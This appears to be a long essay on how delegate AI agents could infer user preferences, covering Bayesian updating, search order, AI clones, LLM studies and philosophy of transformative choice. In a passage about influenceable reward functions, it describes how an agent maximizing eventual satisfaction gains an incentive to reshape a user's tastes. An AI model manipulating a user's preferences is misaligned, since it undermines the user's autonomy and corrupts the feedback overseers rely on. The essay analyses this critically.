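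In 2023, Li and colleagues tested for this kind of influence by comparing the later judgements of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a prompt. They found no shift. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, and individual shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Also, nobody in the study stood to gain from a particular answer, whereas a company that runs a shopping agent may earn more from some products than from others.

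The best argument for informing users is that saying nothing also influences them. If an agent never mentions that boots come in different widths, the buyer will choose by price and color and discover that width matters only on a long walk. When users have no preference yet, there is none for the agent to preserve. They will form one from whatever they happen to see, and accurate information about the options is a better basis than chance or advertising. Good estate agents already do this when they tell first-time renters to visit the street at rush hour, even if the renters never asked about traffic.

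An agent can steer users even if everything it says is true, for example by explaining only the advantages of lyocell. A better test than accuracy is whether relevant facts about the options can change the user's preference, while the order of the examples and the wording of the question do not. Developers could check this by giving similar groups of users the same facts with different examples in a different order. If the groups end up wanting different things, the presentation has steered them. Developers could also show users afterwards what the agent left out and count how many change their minds.

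Within a single conversation, Mara's agent could also show her equally attractive apartments without balconies, say how much a balcony adds to the rent, and accept "I don't mind" as an answer. It should record that it raised the subject, because a preference Mara volunteers is stronger evidence of what she wants than one she agrees to when the agent suggests it.

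## Updating after choices and trials

A user's choices may not match what they told the agent they wanted. Suppose Mara tells her agent she wants an apartment in a modern building. The agent then shows her two pairs of apartments. In each pair, one apartment is in a modern building and the other is in an old one, at similar rents, and both times she prefers the one in the old building. The agent has to combine what she said with what she chose, and later with how she feels after staying in each kind of building.

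### One estimate from three sources

Bayes' rule combines them. Let A be the hypothesis that Mara prefers modern buildings. For pieces of evidence e₁, e₂ and so on,

odds on A afterwards = odds on A before × [P(e₁ if A) / P(e₁ if not A)] × [P(e₂ if A) / P(e₂ if not A)] × …

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%. Each ratio in brackets expresses how reliable a source is. A ratio far from 1 changes the odds a lot, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

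Suppose half of all renters prefer modern buildings, and statements like Mara's are right 80% of the time. Her statement makes the agent 80% sure. Suppose also that she would choose the old building 27% of the time if she preferred modern ones and 73% of the time if she preferred old ones, which are the logit model's figures for two options that differ in value by 1. Her two choices then change the odds to

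4 × (0.27 / 0.73)² ≈ 0.55

or a probability of about 35%. Finally, suppose she spends a weekend in each kind of building and reports that she liked the modern one more, and that such reports are right 85% of the time.

| Evidence so far | Odds on modern | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Her statement | 4.00 | 80% |
| Her first choice, an old building | 1.48 | 60% |
| Her second choice, an old building | 0.55 | 35% |
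| Her report after two weekends | 3.10 | 76% |

These results depend heavily on how reliable statements and choices are. If Mara is careless enough to pick the kind of building she likes less 40% of the time, her two choices still leave the agent 64% sure that she meant what she said. If renters' statements are right only 60% of the time, the original two choices leave the agent 17% sure.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If both modern apartments faced a motorway, the two choices are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A booking the agent made on its own initiative has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

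### Learning how far to trust each source

How much an agent should trust a person's statements and choices depends on the person and the subject. People accurately reported how they had weighed the features of rental homes, but people's stated ideals for a partner hardly predicted whom they liked. In Ellis and Huang's lottery study, choices were the better guide for some participants and written prompts for others. If an agent trusted all of Mara's statements equally, it would probably give too little weight to what she said about apartments or too much to what she said about men.

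It can keep score instead. It might start with the 80% figure for people in general and treat it as worth ten past checks, eight of which came out right. Suppose Mara's statements about men then match her feelings after a date only once in five dates. The agent's figure for her statements about men falls to

(8 + 1) / (10 + 5) = 60%

while a separate tally for apartments stays at 80%. How many past checks the starting figure should count for is a judgement about how much people differ. The tally also needs something to check statements against, because a user's behavior alone can't show which of their choices were mistakes. Reports after experience are the obvious standard, though a bad mood or a rainy weekend can distort them too.

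Five dates is very little data, and Mara might take a year to go on five more. Agents can supplement her data with what they learn from other users.

### Borrowing from people with similar tastes

*Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical film-goer, Sofia, who has to choose between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. She has rated three other films, and her friend Bob gave all three the same ratings. Bob preferred *Fantastic Four*, but her five friends gave *Batman* the higher average rating, 3.2 to 2.6. Bob may have the same taste as Sofia, or they may have agreed on three films by chance.

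The researchers tested such strategies in simulations with about 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. When the simulation used only a few of a person's ratings, the crowd's average best predicted which jokes they would like, because apparent similarity to other people was too unreliable to help. With more ratings, relying on similar people worked better, but the number of ratings needed varied greatly between individuals. People with unusual tastes had the most to gain from finding others like them, since the crowd's average was hard to beat for people with mainstream tastes, even with plenty of data.

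An agent should therefore start by predicting that a new user wants roughly what the average user wants, then shift its predictions toward what similar users want as evidence builds up. At first, this will serve people with unusual tastes worst, and they may leave before the agent has learned enough to help. In dating, the agent would start by favoring men who are generally popular, so it would recommend Ben to Mara instead of Tom.

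Other people's choices are also easy to misread. In experiments by Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2023), participants learned from the actions of people whose tastes might differ from their own. They inferred too much from actions that were weak evidence and too little from actions that were strong evidence, as if they overestimated how many people shared their tastes. An agent that assumes "renters like Mara" all want the same things would make a similar error.

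### What another person's report adds

Someone who has already tried an option can report what it was like. In a speed-dating experiment described in Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested how useful such reports are. Undergraduate women predicted, on a scale of 1 to 100, how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a short profile listing facts such as his height, hometown and favorite movie. Others saw only another woman's rating of her own date with him.

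The women who saw the other woman's rating made prediction errors that were 49% smaller. Yet 84% of the women thought a photograph and profile would help them more with a future date. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel if a peer judged their personality harshly. Seeing another student's reaction to the same judgement reduced their errors by 63%, compared with reading descriptions of the personality types.

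The dating result comes from only 25 predictions, according to the abstract quoted by Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. It is also less useful to a matchmaker than it looks, because a report can improve a woman's prediction just by showing her that speed dates are fun. Women in the study enjoyed their dates more than they had expected, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. If most women rate these dates at about 70 and someone reading a profile guesses 50, a report of 65 improves her guess, even if every man would have received a 65. The 49% figure doesn't show how much the reports would help an agent predict which man Mara would enjoy more.

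The design may also have favored the reports. After making her prediction, each woman saw the kind of information she had not yet seen, so all of them had read another woman's rating before the date. If an enthusiastic rating puts people in a good mood, it helps produce the enjoyment it predicts.

In a passage that Bownds reproduces, Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that another person's report is a better guide than imagination only when people differ little and imagine badly. Gilbert thinks this is usually the case, and told Harvard Magazine for *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that two random people would rank all human experiences in almost the same order. That may be true when the experiences are as different as a weekend in Paris and a blow on the head. But more than half of the variation in speed-daters' desire was specific to the pair, so another woman's opinion of Tom can only partly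 predict Mara's.

An agent can rely most on other people's reports when nearly everyone would react the same way. For example, a former tenant's complaint that the landlord never fixes the heating is useful to any renter. The report should also describe something that happened, because people's guesses about what someone else would want are influenced by their own tastes. In *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, participants' predictions of their partner's health choices correlated at .42 with their own choices.

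### Which option to try first

The user's own experience is usually better evidence than anyone else's, but getting it takes time and sometimes money. Even a four-minute date provides lasting information about whom a person likes, so a short trial can be worthwhile. An agent that can propose several trials has to decide which to propose first and when to stop.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown value, though the searcher knows the probabilities. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and finally keeps the best prize found. Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value z, which satisfies

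cost of opening the box = expected value of max(X − z, 0)

where X is the value of the prize. If the searcher already had something worth z, the expected gain from opening the box would exactly pay for opening it. The rule is to open the box with the highest z first, and to stop once the best prize so far is worth more than the z of every unopened box.

Suppose a trial lowers the total payoff by 1. A safe option is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4, and a risky one 10 or 0, so both average 5.

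safe option: ½ × (6 − 4) = 1, so z = 4

risky option: ½ × (10 − 8) = 1, so z = 8

The searcher should try the risky option first. Half the time it is worth 10, and the search ends after one trial. Otherwise the searcher tries the safe option. The expected result is 6 after costs. Starting with the safe option gives only 5.5, because the searcher then always tries the risky one too, even after finding a 6.

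The best option to try first may be the one with the lower expected value. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies for making the same product. One costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The first technology has a much higher expected value, but the company should start with the second, because a success would end the search.

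Applied to dating, the rule favors a man whom Mara might adore or find dull over one she would probably find pleasant. An agent that always proposed the candidate with the highest average estimate would pass him over. Because Mara is the one who spends the evening, the agent should tell her when it is suggesting a long shot. It should also count the risk of a miserable or unsafe date as part of the cost, since z does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are.

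Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't easily survive changes to its assumptions, and a delegate agent would break several of them:

- **The options are independent.** If Mara dislikes one modern apartment, the agent should expect less of the others. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation values still give the best order for a large class of searchers who learn as they go.
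- **The searcher can go back.** A good apartment may be gone by the time Mara has seen the others, and so may a good date.
- **The searcher must try an option before taking it.** Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and finds that both the order and the stopping point can change. In the example above, if the risky option proves worthless, the searcher should take the safe one untried, because a trial could no longer change the decision. The expected result rises from 6 to 6.5.
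- **There is one kind of trial.** Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025), in *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, add a cheap partial look, like a remote job interview before an onsite visit. The exact solution becomes very hard to compute, but simple thresholds identified the best action in more than 92% of the situations they simulated. Partial looks were most useful when there were many similar options.
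- **The probabilities are known.** *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) studies searchers who lack clear probabilities, which is common when the options are complex and unfamiliar.

A ten-minute video call before a date is a partial look of this kind. It would be most useful when the agent has a dozen candidates it can hardly tell apart.

### A few meetings or a great many clones

In Weitzman's model, inspecting each option has a cost, but software can compare thousands of profiles at almost no cost. In Liang's model of AI clones, some number of real meetings always beats such a search, and two meetings suffice if there are enough attributes. The proof assumes that candidates are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 around the user, with one dimension for each attribute, and that the clones' errors are independent and normally distributed.

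In Liang's simulation, two meetings beat a platform with 10,000 clones from about 150 attributes upward, but the two methods then differ by at most about 0.003. The difference is small because almost everyone in a ball with many dimensions is near the edge. With 150 attributes, a random stranger is at an average distance of 0.993 from the user, and the closer of two strangers is at 0.990 on average. Only about one person in seven million is closer than 0.9. Almost everyone in the simulation is therefore a poor match, and no practical search helps much. Speed-daters, by contrast, liked some people far more than others.

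The accuracy of the clones matters much more when there are few attributes. With one attribute, three in-person meetings beat any platform if the clones' errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it takes 17 meetings, which is more than most people would be willing to go through. Liang shows that for any fixed number of attributes, the platform's best match approaches a perfect one as the errors shrink.

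But the clones' errors may not be purely random. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews studies in which language models imitating people drifted toward the average answer. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI clones, warns that a model can match a population without representing individuals accurately. If every clone kept only half of its owner's difference from the average, the clones would show only half of the real differences between people, but the random errors would not shrink. An error of 0.25 would then be as harmful as an error of 0.5 would be without this shrinkage.

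A delegate agent can also combine clones and meetings by using clones to pick a shortlist for its user to meet. Liang conjectures that this would hardly help when there are many attributes, because the shortlist would be little better than a random selection. But it helps a lot in the example with one attribute and errors of 0.25. If the user meets the three best candidates from an unlimited pool of clones, the closest is about 0.12 away on average, compared with 0.25 for three people met at random. The user would have to meet seven or eight random people to do as well.

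The case against clones depends on how many separate qualities matter in a partner, which nobody knows. Liang cites the failure to predict attraction from questionnaires as evidence that the number is large. But questionnaires would also fail if attraction depended on what happens when two people meet, which no set of attributes would capture. Liang also proves that a platform shortlists people with accurate clones more often than equally suitable people with inaccurate ones, so Mara might never hear of a good match who shares little data.

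### How well language models update

An agent built on a language model may not follow Bayes' rule unless its developers make it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this with simulated travellers in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and a traveller could have any of 624 sets of preferences. The researchers compared the models with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

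They also trained some small models to copy an assistant that always knew the right flight, and others to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. They call the second method Bayesian teaching. The table shows accuracy on new sets of flights.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People doing the same task | 39% | 47% |
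| Gemma 2 9B, a small model | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would score 33%. Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round, and having 30 rounds instead of five didn't help much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option.

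A model learns more from the program's educated guesses than from right answers, because the guesses always follow from what the traveller has done so far. After one round, nobody could work out the right answer from the evidence, so a model that copies it learns to be confident without grounds. The trained models also improved at recommending hotels and at shopping for real products, neither of which they had practised.

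In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. When the model trained on guesses disagreed, it usually favoured the program's second choice over its third. They could also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from its internal activity. Transferring these estimates into the model trained on right answers improved that model's recommendations, but they were still not as good as those of the model trained on guesses.

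Both trained models could handle one random choice among the traveller's five, but did significantly worse with three. Real users' choices probably fall between these two levels of randomness. The simulated travellers had fixed preferences and never stated them, so the task didn't test whether the models could combine statements with choices. The trained models are also old. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, learned about as much from 13 choices as a standard economic model did, without special training.

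The order of evidence can affect a language model's predictions, according to *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference. Under Bayes' rule, Mara's statement and two choices should lead to 35% in any order. Developers can test for this weakness by giving an agent the same history in several orders and checking whether its recommendation changes. A safer design would have the language model estimate the reliabilities and ordinary code do the multiplication.

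### When the preference itself changes

Order should matter if Mara's preferences have changed, because her recent choices are then better evidence than her old ones. An agent can allow for this by letting its confidence fade. If p is its probability that she prefers modern buildings, and h is the chance that her preference has reversed since it last checked, then

new p = p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × h

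If the agent was 90% sure of a renter's preference a year ago and thinks one renter in ten changes their mind in a year (h = 0.1), it should now be 82% sure. h might be small for a taste in films, but it should be large for how someone who has just had a baby feels about noise, stairs and distance from a park.

A single surprising choice is weak evidence that a user's preference has changed. With the figures above, a user whose preference hasn't changed will choose against it 27% of the time. Four such choices in a row would happen about once in 190 sets of four, so a real change becomes a likely explanation, unless the choices share some other cause. The agent can often save time by asking, since people usually know that they have changed jobs or started saving for a house.

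Changes that the agent caused are harder to handle. Suppose it shows Mara mostly new buildings for two months, and she begins to choose them. She may just be choosing the best of what she sees, without any change in her preference. The agent can check by including some old buildings of similar quality. If she still picks the new ones, her taste may have changed, but this doesn't show whether the agent changed it. To find that out, developers would have to compare her with similar users who saw a more balanced selection.

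*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this problem. In the usual model of an AI system's decisions, a fixed function R scores each action. This paper instead uses R_θ, where θ represents the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same outcome can therefore be good by one version of the person's preferences and bad by another.

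For example, suppose an agent could show Mara a variety of apartments, which would leave her tastes unchanged and find her one she rates 7. Or it could show her only new buildings for two months, which would change her tastes and lead to an apartment she rates 9 afterwards but would have rated 5 before. An agent that tries to maximize her eventual satisfaction will show her only new buildings. It has an incentive to make her easier to please, even if nobody intended that.

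Judging everything by a user's original tastes would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize an agent that helped a first-time renter discover how much she values quiet. The paper compares eight possible goals for the system. Each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment methods can reward questionable influence when preferences change.

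No formula determines which preference changes are acceptable, but an agent can at least avoid benefiting from the ones it causes. It can give less weight to a preference that appeared only after the user saw a one-sided selection of options.

### Whether to act, ask, try or hand back the choice

An agent with an estimate, a list of options and a rough idea of each source's reliability can decide what to do next as follows:

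1. **Act** if no question or trial is likely to improve the choice by more than it costs, or if the user can cheaply undo a mistake. Ertner, in *Optimal Search with Costly Returns*, studies searchers who can either inspect an option first or take it and pay to return it. With free returns, ordering the hiking boots may be the cheapest way to find out whether they fit.
2. **Ask** if the user probably knows the answer and it could change the choice by enough to justify the interruption.
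3. **Propose a trial** if the user is unlikely to know until they have tried the option, and the expected improvement is worth more than the time and money.
4. **Return the choice** if a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and the agent's pick depends on reliabilities it can't pin down or on a preference it may have created.

Suppose Mara would find living in the kind of building she prefers worth an extra $100 a month. After her statement and two choices, the agent is 65% sure that she prefers old buildings. Asking again would probably get the same statement. A weekend in each kind of building would raise the chance of a right choice from 65% to 85%. For a one-year lease, that improvement is worth 0.20 × $1,200, or $240, so the agent should propose the two weekends if she would value the money and trouble they take at less than $240. For a one-month sublet, the weekends are worth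 only $20, and the agent should book the old building without them.

If Mara has to sign the one-year lease tomorrow, there is no time for a trial, so the agent's pick depends on how carefully she chose between the listings. The old building is the better choice if she picks the kind of building she likes less 27% of the time, but the modern one is better if she does so 40% of the time. Unless the agent has enough records to tell which rate is closer to hers, it should show her one apartment of each kind, point out that her choices didn't match what she said, and let her decide.

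## What the agent should follow when statements and choices conflict

Even if Mara's agent could predict everything she would say, choose and feel, it would still have to decide what to do when these conflict. On Sunday she tells it to help her save $400 a month toward a deposit on an apartment. Most Fridays she comes home tired and orders an $80 dinner. The agent should predict the dinner, but because it acts for her, it also has to decide whether to place the order, remind her of the deposit, or do something else.

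In their lottery study, Ellis and Huang could treat the user's next choice as the right answer. A delegate agent has no such answer to check against. Like the smart pantry, it could predict its user's choices well and still serve that user badly.

### Forecasts and requirements

Some of these conflicts disappear once the agent distinguishes forecasts from requirements. "I will like ambitious people" is a forecast of Mara's feelings, and it is probably wrong if she meets twenty ambitious men and likes few of them. "I will not date someone who does not want children" is a requirement. It limits whom she will date but doesn't predict whom she will find attractive, so strong attraction to a man who doesn't want children is no evidence against it. She may have adopted the rule because she expects this to happen.

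An agent that treats every statement as a requirement will reject too many people. Suppose 100 men near Mara want children and 30 of them are ambitious. If the agent requires both, it rejects 70 men she could have a family with, quite possibly including Tom, because they lack a trait that may hardly affect whom she likes.

An agent that treats every statement as a forecast makes the opposite mistake. If it tallies how often her statements match her feelings, it will count each enjoyable date with a man who doesn't want children as an error on her part. After a few such dates, it will conclude that she doesn't really mind and stop checking whether the men it suggests want children. She may then discover two years into a relationship that her partner doesn't.

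The partner studies tested how well people's ideals work as forecasts. Weak results don't show that anyone should give up a requirement. For example, a woman who leaves a man she loves because he doesn't want children isn't mistaken about her feelings.

The wording of a statement doesn't always show which kind it is. "Nobody shorter than me" sounds like a requirement, but it may rest on a forecast that Mara couldn't be attracted to a shorter man. The agent can ask, "If you met a shorter man and liked him a lot, would you be glad I had introduced you?" If she says yes, her height rule is a forecast, and the agent can test it with a date or two. She would probably say no to the same question about a man who doesn't want children. A renter who refuses any commute over 40 minutes may have to collect a child from school by six, or may just expect to hate the journey, in which case a trial could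 disprove the expectation.

Requirements can change too, but the user should be the one to change them. If Mara agrees to a fourth date with a man who doesn't want children, the agent has reason to ask her whether the requirement still stands, but not to delete it without asking.

This distinction doesn't settle what to do about the Friday dinners, because Mara's savings plan isn't a forecast of what she will enjoy and she never said it was absolute. In conflicts like this, an agent could follow the user's considered statements, choices, or later satisfaction, or a standard of what a good assistant would do.

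### Considered statements

When Mara made her plan, she compared a year of dinners with an apartment, but on Friday she is comparing one dinner with an hour of cooking. The plan expresses what she endorses when she considers the whole year, and it may be her only way to tell the agent that she wants to break an old habit.

People's choices also adapt to their circumstances. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this point from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticizes the idea that AI should simply satisfy preferences. For example, a nurse who has only been offered night shifts may stop applying for anything else. An agent that copied her applications would keep her on nights, even though she would have said she wanted days if it had asked.

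The main objection is that making a statement requires no immediate sacrifice, so a person can easily say on Sunday that they will give up Friday's dinner. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a related dispute among economists. Some trust choices made in advance because they avoid lapses of self-control, while others trust choices made at the time because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think that a person's pattern of choices can't show which side is right.

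A partial reply is that the agent can find out how carefully a user has thought about a statement. After a month, it could tell Mara that keeping to the plan would have meant skipping three dinners, and ask whether she still wants to follow it. If she renews the plan knowing this, the agent has better grounds for holding her to it.

### Choices, including inconsistent ones

Someone who says she would pay for quiet, but takes the cheaper apartment on the main road, has accepted real noise in exchange for real savings. Her choice may also reflect things she could not have put into words, such as how the rooms felt. Following choices is also politically attractive because it limits how far an agent, or the company behind it, can overrule a user in the name of what the user "really" wants.

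The trouble is that choices conflict with one another, not just with statements. Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule for this situation:

x is better than y for a person if that person never chooses y when x is available

The rule has to hold under all conditions of choice, such as different times of choosing or different orders of the options. Suppose Mara is ordering dinner for eight o'clock. She picks salad over pizza if she orders in the morning, but pizza over salad if she orders at half past seven. She never picks a cold sandwich when either of the others is available. By this rule, salad and pizza are both better for her than the sandwich, but neither is better than the other.

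Bernheim and Rangel prove, under weak assumptions, that their rule never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. So an agent could safely use the rule to remove the sandwich from the list, but not to choose between salad and pizza, which is the decision it needed help with.

Bernheim and Rangel would go further and discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, if someone picks x after hearing two options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing and the room is dark, the first choice is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel use such evidence, including the person's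 own report of having overlooked something, to help decide which choices to count, but not to replace choices altogether.

Mara's agent could ignore the pizza order if the app had hidden the salad on a second page, but if she saw both dishes clearly, both choices count. The agent should also be wary of choices from very long lists. In another of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, loosely based on an experiment, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but nothing when there are thirty. Similarly, a user who rejects all thirty apartments on a list may still want to move.

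### Later satisfaction

The user experiences the result, and that experience can correct both a bad forecast and a bad choice. If Mara loves spending time with Tom, it hardly matters that her form and her pattern of likes both suggested someone else.

However, a user's satisfaction doesn't make up for an unmet requirement. If a vegetarian's agent orders a soup without checking the ingredients and it contains chicken stock, the agent has failed, even if the user doesn't know about the stock and rates the soup ten out of ten.

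*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) raises the deeper problem that expecting to be glad of a choice is not always a good reason to make it. People often decide this way, and it can be sensible, as when Harman stays in to finish a paper instead of going to the movies. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness would be reasonable and would not depend on any false belief, yet it still seems a bad reason to have a baby at fourteen. If she waited, she would probably be glad of that too, so the same reasoning would support both having the baby now and waiting.

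Ordinary decisions can have the same structure. Mara moves into a modern building, makes friends with her neighbors, and a year later is delighted with the agent's choice. She might have made equally good friends in the old building, so her delight shows that the apartment worked out, but not that it was the better of the two. An agent that had influenced her tastes beforehand could get a high rating even if it had chosen badly.

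These objections are weaker when the user can compare both options and the experience doesn't change what the user cares about. A hiker who walks a mile in each of two pairs of boots can report which pair fits better. For longer commitments, developers could compare the satisfaction of similar people who chose differently, though people who rate their lives by different standards would still be hard to compare. The economist Bernheim thinks attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties.

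### Choices that change the chooser

Some decisions change the standard by which the user will judge them. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) introduces the problem with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. The change is permanent, and you have only a few moments to decide. Friends who have accepted say that they love their new lives and that you can't understand the appeal until you join them. You can't tell whether they discovered something wonderful or the bite changed what they want.

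Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what it is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes what they care about or how they see themselves. Her real-life example is having a first child. People often decide by asking whether they would prefer life as a parent, but Paul argues that they can't know what that life would be like for them, and that becoming a parent will change their priorities. What people say they want beforehand may therefore be based on too little knowledge, and their later satisfaction will depend on priorities that the choice itself has changed.

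Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that people can treat their own future values as one more thing they are uncertain about. If 70% of a large sample of similar people place a high value on being a parent, a person with no other evidence could reasonably be 70% confident of doing the same. That confidence should disappear if the people in the sample turn out to have very different values from that person's in every other part of life. Paul worries that a decision based on other people's reports isn't authentically one's own. Pettigrew answers that people consult the reports to learn about themselves, not to defer to the majority.

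In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) defends relying on what parents say and considers the objection that they may be unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. An agent that collected such reports would face the same problem.

Even perfect reports would leave a question about whose values count. Pettigrew's model adds up the value of an outcome to the person at different times, with a weight for each. With only a present and a future self, it becomes

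value of an outcome = (1 − w) × value to the present self + w × value to the future self

Suppose a man who values time with friends rates adopting a child at 4 and not adopting at 6. If he adopts, he will come to value family more and rate his life at 9. If he doesn't, his values won't change and he will still rate it at 6. Let w be the weight on his future rating and 1 − w the weight on his current one. Adopting is then worth 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w, and not adopting is worth 6, so he should adopt if w is above 0.4. More data about parents would make the 9 more accurate, but it would not determine what w should be.

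One proposal is to give less weight to future selves whose values are very different from the person's current ones. This would let a left-wing voter discount the views of a right-wing future self. Pettigrew points out that it would also let someone reject parenthood just because parents care about different things, which seems narrow-minded. He leaves the question open.

A delegate agent will rarely face a choice this stark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that love changes people gradually, and that having coffee with a new acquaintance isn't transformative. An agent can therefore arrange Mara's coffee with Tom without deciding which future Mara to serve. If she later asks whether to emigrate with him, it can find people who made a similar move and report what they say about it, including those who regret it, but it should not pick a value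 of w for her.

### The standards of a good assistant

People usually expect a doctor or a financial adviser to do more than carry out a client's wishes. A doctor, for example, should explain the risks of an operation and refuse to prescribe something harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should similarly follow the standards that suit their role. They think matching preferences is reasonable in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. For an AI that helps someone with many parts of life over many years, they propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard.

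By their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, or that a preference in one part of life applies to another without good reason. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the user understand them and stays neutral about which is best. When a passing request conflicts with the user's deeper values, it gives priority to those values, but it leaves the user free to change them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of sending a cruel message, or refuse to send it.

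Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already work partly this way. People who rate chatbots' answers for training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not whether they personally would have wanted it.

One worry is that "good assistant" is vague, so whoever defines it gains power over the user. One user may want an assistant that nags them about saving money, while another would find that insufferable. A company could also describe whatever suits its business as good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they have no definitive list of standards and say that society should decide on them collectively, but people would still disagree in that process about what the standards should be.

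Still, people who disagree about whether Mara should order dinner could agree that her agent should not hide the cost, invent a preference for her or exploit her tiredness. These standards limit how the agent acts and leave her to decide what is worth having. The agent still needs the other three approaches to choose what to do within those limits. A good assistant would follow a requirement she had stated, but would use her experience to correct a forecast of what she would like.

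### When recommendations follow people's ideals

Several experiments have tested systems that give weight to people's ideals or statements instead of only their behavior. All of them concern news or social media, where companies usually rank items by engagement, meaning behavior such as clicks, replies and time spent.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one set of models to predict the actual ratings and another to predict the ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and each was then recommended one of the remaining ten. Some got the article with the highest predicted actual rating, some got the one with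 the highest predicted ideal rating, and others got a random one. The models trained on ideal ratings were more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a paternity scandal.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model would have picked different articles. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a 7-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
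|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal recommendations were also willing to pay more for the service. Later satisfaction depended on how it was measured, because people enjoyed one kind of article more but felt better off after reading the other. An agent that asks "How was it?" may therefore learn something different from one that asks "Was it worth your time?"

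The drawback in the first row is larger than it may look. Participants had to read something, so they could only choose between the recommended article and one drawn at random from the ten. When the system served their ideals, 60% chose the random draw. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, to compare reactions fairly. On a real service, people who didn't open the recommended article would get no benefit from it.

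The experiment also compared two kinds of statement, since both the "actual" and the "ideal" ratings came from survey questions. Participants gave their opinions immediately after reading one article. Someone may say that personal finance tips made them better off because that seems the right thing to say. Khambatta and colleagues didn't check whether anyone later saved more money.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets overall, and rated its political tweets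 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose the tweets. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

The researchers then re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user had asked for and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because fewer came from the other political side. They contained less hostility toward the user's own side but about as much toward the other. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. No user had requested this adjustment, which reflected the researchers' view of what a good feed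 should contain.

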